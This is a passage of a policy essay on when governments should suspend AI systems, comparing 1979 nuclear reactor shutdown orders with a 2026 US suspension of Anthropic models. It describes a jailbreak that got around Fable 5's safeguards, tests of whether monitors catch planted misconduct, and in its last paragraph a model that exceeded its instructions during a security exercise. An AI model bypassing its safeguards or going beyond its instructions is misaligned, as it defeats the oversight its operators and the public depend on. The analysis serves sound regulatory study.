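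Two weeks after the order, the NRC gave Congress a rough estimate that implies, at worst, about a 1 in 200 chance per year at each site of an earthquake stronger than the plant was designed to keep running through. Over five months, that is about 1 in 480. On that estimate, the order was worth its cost only if such an earthquake would have caused about $19 billion in damage on average. The NRC's later estimates were higher, reaching 1 in 20 per year for the Maine Yankee plant. That plant stayed closed for about ten weeks at a cost of roughly $32 million, so closing it was worthwhile if the average damage would have been about $3 billion. Even $3 billion may be too high an estimate of the average damage, since many such earthquakes would not have caused a meltdown. Beaver Valley turned out to need few repairs, including changes to six pipe supports. The NRC did not know this in March, but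 it could have asked whether the cost was reasonable.

Devanney, a critic of the order, says it raised American oil demand by 180,000 barrels a day during the Iranian oil crisis. The NRC's figures add up to only about 75,000, because Beaver Valley's replacement power came from coal. Even by the lower figure, shutting down a dangerous system can hurt people far from it.

Shutting down an AI system at short notice could itself harm people who rely on it, such as patients at a hospital that uses it to check prescriptions. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off allied governments that relied on the company's model. A regulator can reduce such harm by letting critical users keep the service under supervision, or by giving them time to switch to another supplier.

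Shutting down a model can also deprive defenders of a tool for finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (a summary of its proposals, not Amodei's essay of the same title) credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. If a government withdraws a model like that, the flaws remain, and attackers may find them with a different model.

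Unpredictable orders also affect companies that never receive one. In a post quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer argue that arbitrary, unexplained orders will make developers "slow-walk new models". This is a good objection to unexplained orders, but it is much weaker against orders that follow published criteria, because companies can prepare for those.

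##### A test that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a regulator tests whether the monitors on Larkfield's newest public model would catch serious misconduct. Based on experience with other developers, the regulator initially estimates a 10% chance that they would miss it. The test fails 90% of defective monitoring systems but also 20% of sound ones.

Of 1,000 companies in Larkfield's position, 100 would have defective monitors, and 90 of those would fail. The other 900 would have sound monitors, and 180 of those would fail. Given that Larkfield fails, the chance that its monitors are defective is 90 out of 270, or one in three.

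Suppose also that defective monitors create a 1 in 500 chance each week of a $30 billion accident, for an average loss of $60 million a week. Suspending the model costs Larkfield and its customers $9 million a week. A suspension is worth its cost if

chance of a defect × $60 million > $9 million,

so the chance must be above 15%.

| Evidence | Chance of a defect | Expected harm per week | Suspend? |
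|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | $6 million | No |
| Failed one test | 33% | $20 million | Yes |
| Failed one, then passed an independent second test | 6% | $3.5 million | No |
| Failed two independent tests | 69% | $42 million | Yes |

After the first failure, the regulator should suspend the model and inspect the monitors thoroughly. If that takes three weeks, it costs $27 million and avoids $60 million of expected harm. If the monitors are defective, Larkfield needs five more weeks to repair them, which costs another $45 million. The expected cost of the whole suspension is $27 million plus a third of $45 million, or $42 million.

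A suspension that ends only when the monitors work would cost $42 million and avoid about $2.1 billion of expected harm. A permanent ban would avoid the same harm but cost $936 million over the two years the model would otherwise have stayed in use. The ban still looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing, but it makes sense only if nobody can repair the monitors, and the regulator should lift it if someone later finds a way to do so.

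No regulator would know these numbers precisely. If the accident would cost $10 billion instead of $30 billion, the threshold rises to 45%, and one failed test no longer justifies a suspension. A second test adds little information if it uses the same kinds of planted misconduct as the first, because both will miss the same flaws.

#### No milder measure is enough

In a letter to Congress, the NRC (1979) explained why it had rejected three alternatives to closing the reactors. Running them at lower power would not have reduced the pressure in the pipes. Watching for earthquakes would not have helped, because nobody could predict them. Extra staff would probably not have changed what happened in the first moments of an earthquake.

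An AI regulator should have to write the same kind of explanation, and it would often find that a milder measure works. When 11 unauthorised people at Larkfield could copy its weights, a new password and a second approval solved the problem without a shutdown. If agents lack monitoring, the company might remove their internet access and permission to edit important code. Limiting the number of requests is more like running a reactor at lower power, because it reduces how often something can go wrong but not how bad one failure could be.

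Permanent bans usually fail at this step. In April 2026 Representative Morgan McGarvey (2026) urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, citing at least ten accidents that had each destroyed one of the planes. The FAA approved a repair. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx resumed flights in May after replacing a component in the engine mounting, and that it expects to use the planes until 2032. UPS, which had operated the plane that crashed, chose to retire its MD-11s. The suspension kept the public safe while each company decided whether its planes were worth repairing.

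#### The order will work

Larkfield can close its own service within minutes, but it cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown excluded those copies, so a developer that published its weights could have complied without being able to stop most copies of its model. The EU's power to recall a model has the same limit. The Commission could make a provider remove a download page, but people who already had the weights could keep using and sharing them.

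An order against an open-weight model fully works only if it comes before the weights are published, which limits how long a regulator can wait for evidence. Suppose a model causes $60 million of harm a week on average. If Larkfield offers it only through its own service and the regulator acts after two weeks, the expected harm is $120 million. If Larkfield publishes the weights and people use them for two years, the expected harm is about $6.2 billion.

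Supporters of open models can reply that the permanence of a released model is also its great advantage. No government can take it away from a hospital or security team, whether by mistake or to punish its developer. This is a strong reason to leave most open-weight models alone and block publication only when an independent assessment finds that a model could do severe harm that its users could not prevent.

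A missing off switch causes a different problem, because a company without one cannot obey an order to shut its system down. The check for an off switch therefore has to happen before training or release, as SB 1047 would have required. A drill in which the company shuts down a running copy while an inspector watches would be better evidence than a written plan. Anthropic lists infrastructure for containing or shutting down systems outside their developers' control as a promising research direction, so such infrastructure may not exist yet.

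### Mistaken and political orders

Even a well-designed power can come to be held by people who misuse it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a White House able to veto releases could extract concessions from developers, because their revenue would depend on its approval. The first demands might serve the public, but later ones might restrict what a model can say.

Compulsory approval also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. Encode reports Thierer's view that it could be a "prior restraint", a rule requiring people to get government permission before they express something. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) propose a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI but see a similar difficulty. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class limits on open release or on customers'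 access as administrative prior restraints. An order to secure badly guarded weights should be easier to defend in court than a general power to approve releases, because it has nothing to do with what the model might output.

The 1979 orders are a good example of how to limit official discretion. The order for the first reactor at Surry, Virginia, signed by Denton (1979), described the error and named the safety standard that the pipes had to meet. It gave the owner 48 hours to shut down and 20 days to answer or request a hearing. The reactor could restart once the owner had redone the calculations and made any necessary repairs. An official who wanted to punish a company for its politics would struggle to write such an order convincingly.

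Anthropic also suggests requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, giving developers access to fast court review, and having emergency orders lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. These protections would shorten an abusive order and make issuing one riskier for the official responsible, although a few weeks offline could still do a company lasting damage.

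Officials also need clear rules for ending a suspension. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and FlightGlobal reports that it lifted the order 20 months later. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* let existing aircraft fly again only after specified corrections, maintenance, and new pilot training. The NRC was less systematic about letting closed nuclear plants restart. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, found the NRC's restart decisions reasonable but said the agency needed criteria for making them.

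### Which orders pass every step

The answers differ from one feature to another. The table assumes a model capable of severe harm and considers only temporary orders.

| Missing feature | Is the risk unacceptable? | Can the regulator tell? | Is it worth the cost? | Would a milder measure do? | Would an order work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure weights | Yes | Yes, by checking real access | Usually, if the repair is quick | Often, by removing access | Yes, if the weights go offline before a theft |
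| Monitoring of internal agents | Yes, if they have wide permissions | Mostly, with planted misconduct | Usually, since few outsiders depend on them | Sometimes, by narrowing permissions | Yes, if it stops internal use |
| Misuse safeguards | Yes, if one answer could be enough | Mostly, by attacking them | Depends on who relies on the model | Often, by blocking some subjects or customers | Yes, unless the weights are public |
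| An off switch | Yes | Yes, with a drill | Yes before release, less clearly afterwards | Rarely | Only before copies spread |

The case for a shutdown is strongest for unmonitored agents inside a company, because the danger is real, an inspector can check for it, and hardly anyone outside the company loses a service. The case for withdrawing a popular public model is weaker, because more people depend on it and restricting certain subjects or customers may be enough. Deleting weights hardly ever passes the fourth step, since the company can store them offline instead.

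A law should therefore let a regulator suspend the specific activity that the missing feature makes dangerous, for a limited time and with written conditions for restarting it. The regulator should have to present evidence for all five claims, in a form that the developer can challenge and a court can check. In an emergency, it could act first and present the evidence within days.

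## The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market three days after their release. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety that authorised this, so the Commerce Department used export law. The case is an imperfect test of the argument for shutting down systems that lack key safety features, because the public model, Fable 5, had safeguards and the dispute was about whether they were good enough.

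### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that used it to find and fix software flaws. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials did not object.

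Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

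On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called officials. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off all customers' access to both models by about 10 p.m.

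On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations and to its own foreign staff. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list covered more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable stayed blocked until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. The public regained access the next day.

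### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account. He said that a trusted partner had found a bypass serious enough to amount to a working "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic's chief executive refused when the administration asked him to fix it or pull the model. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the government imposed the controls "reluctantly". Another source told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

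Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known. The company later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could reproduce the only exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents.

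The accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the 90-minute demand came in a 1 p.m. call that gave no details of the threat. Anthropic left the models online until the letter arrived, so officials are right that it declined to withdraw them voluntarily. But nobody could have trained and tested a fix in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could meet the demand to fix or withdraw the models only by withdrawing them.

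The two sides were partly addressing different questions: Anthropic tested what the bypass had already produced, while officials worried about what else it might release from a model with unusual hacking skills. One official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. Kimi's ability to find the same flaws does not settle what else the bypass might release. An independent test of whether the bypass worked for harder attacks would have settled that.

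A narrow bypass is weak evidence of a serious defect if almost every safeguard has one. In an example with invented percentages, a regulator starts with a 10% estimate that Fable's safeguards are seriously defective. If testers find a narrow bypass in 99% of defective systems and 95% of sound ones, finding one raises the estimate only to 10.4%. A universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of harmful help, is much stronger evidence. If testers find one in 40% of defective systems and 2% of sound ones, finding one raises the estimate to 69%. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses and that nobody had found a universal one for Fable.

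Officials could answer that a model this capable should not be public while its safeguards have any weaknesses. This position is coherent, but Anthropic warned that applying it across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company fixed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which had prompted the order.

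Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, for testing before release
- quick notice of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

It is harder to say which of these steps ended the controls. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" and adequate safeguards without describing them. Wingrove and Metz wrote in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that it was unclear what the company had been required to do. Fortune (2026) reported that, when Fable returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure its "alignment" with US interests. He did not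 appear to mean alignment in the technical sense.

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, yet it came back first, to users the government had approved. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could use the models as about the weakness in Fable's safeguards.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

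About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted the limits as a short-term step but argued that such a process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. After CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release it to everyone on 9 July.

A White House official then denied that the administration had given OpenAI permission. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official says that no permission is "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. That matches the June executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with officials approving individual customers two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models offline.

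### Is remote use of a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence, effective immediately. It has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* treats the tool as familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic directive as unprecedented.

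Lutnick relied on one power to control exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and another to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for using the first power, but finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

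Export law also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Letting a French engineer open the model's weights in Anthropic's San Francisco office fits this description fairly well. Answering a customer's question through the model does not, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. He distinguishes the model's weights from its outputs and from access to the running model. Controls on weights fit the law best, but they would affect Anthropic's foreign staff, not ordinary customers. Some outputs might count as controlled "technology" if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But to bar all foreign access for that reason, the government would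 have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, so the legal argument depends on the same disputed facts.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. Commerce's export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

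Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The government's position therefore looks weak for ordinary customers but considerably stronger for employees who handle the weights.

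Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made a ruling on the central question less urgent.

### Was the procedure fair?

As with the 1979 order that closed the Surry nuclear reactor (see the previous section), officials acted quickly on a risk that had not yet caused an accident. Lutnick's letter required licences "until further notice" (quoted in News Times, 2026).

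| Part of a fair procedure | Surry reactor, 1979 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard | Named in the order | None named |
| Disclosed evidence | A description of the calculation error | No specific reason in the letter |
| Equal treatment | Orders for four other reactors with the same serious fault | No order for other models that could find the same flaws |
| Proportionate scope | One reactor | Every foreign national, and in practice every customer |
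| Appeal | 20 days to answer or request a hearing | An application to Commerce for a licence |
| Conditions for return | New calculations and any necessary repairs | None in the letter |

#### Standard and evidence

The government had no standard against which Anthropic could have checked Fable before release. The voluntary testing scheme announced on 2 June was not ready, since agencies had until August to decide which models it covered. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Lutnick's letter imposed the pre-approval that the June executive order had ruled out, with even less process.

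If officials believed that attackers could soon use Fable to break into banks, they could not have waited until August. But they didn't publish the letter or their evidence afterwards, and the public saw the letter's text on 16 June only because Bloomberg obtained it.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency process in the law on emerging technologies.

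Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He may be right, but without seeing the assessment, nobody outside the government could judge whether it justified the order.

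#### Equal treatment and scope

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken this explanation, since they show that officials also worried about a comparable model from a company on better terms with the White House. But the limits don't explain why models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale, or why OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

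The order's scope is harder to defend. Officials feared hostile intelligence services, but the order also cut off allied governments and many people who defend computer networks. Rozenshtein notes that restrictions on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Just Security finds the timing ironic. A week before the order, the White House had told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system they depended on, and the order then took such a system away from allied governments.

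A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block all cybersecurity work on Fable until it repaired the safeguards, while letting approved defenders keep using Mythos 5. It is not clear that Anthropic could have done this reliably within hours. But the government should have had to explain why a narrower order would not work, as the nuclear regulator did when it rejected milder measures in 1979.

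#### Appeal and return

Anthropic could apply for a licence only to the department that had imposed the requirement. Sacks said publicly that the controls should end once the company repaired the bypass, but Anthropic had no test it could pass to show that it had done so. Some officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build. Even after easing the order, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

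Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. It would score four things: how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could learn the technique. A regulator could use the scale to set a threshold for suspending a model. The regulator should not leave the scoring to the companies, since a developer facing a suspension has a reason to call a bypass minor.

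Members of Congress also objected to the method. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told another member that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. If the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace this arrangement with real standards and a defined procedure.

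### What the withdrawal showed

Anthropic withdrew the models less than five hours after the letter arrived, although it said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A government can therefore stop public use of a frontier model the same day if the developer controls the servers and cooperates.

However, Anthropic could not withdraw the models only from the people the order named. R Street notes that customers do not state their nationality when they register and can easily disguise their location, and that an American could forward the answers to someone abroad. A minimum standard could require developers to be able to quickly block particular subjects or groups of customers, giving regulators an alternative to shutting down the whole service.

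The case provides less evidence about the disruption a withdrawal can cause, because Claude Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* did warn of interruptions for businesses whose software automatically used the newest model.

The speed of the withdrawal also does not show that it was warranted. Nobody has publicly identified an attack that it prevented. A quiet 18 days would be expected if the danger was small or if the order removed a real danger in time. The repair shows that Anthropic could block the reported technique, but not how much harm the technique would have done. Amazon's report and CAISI's test results would be much better evidence.

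Mythos 5's attacks during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise in July do not show that the order was right either. Lutnick restricted the model because foreigners might misuse it, but in July the model itself exceeded its instructions in a test conducted by an allied government. He had already lifted the controls by then, and the fix he had accepted did not address that risk.
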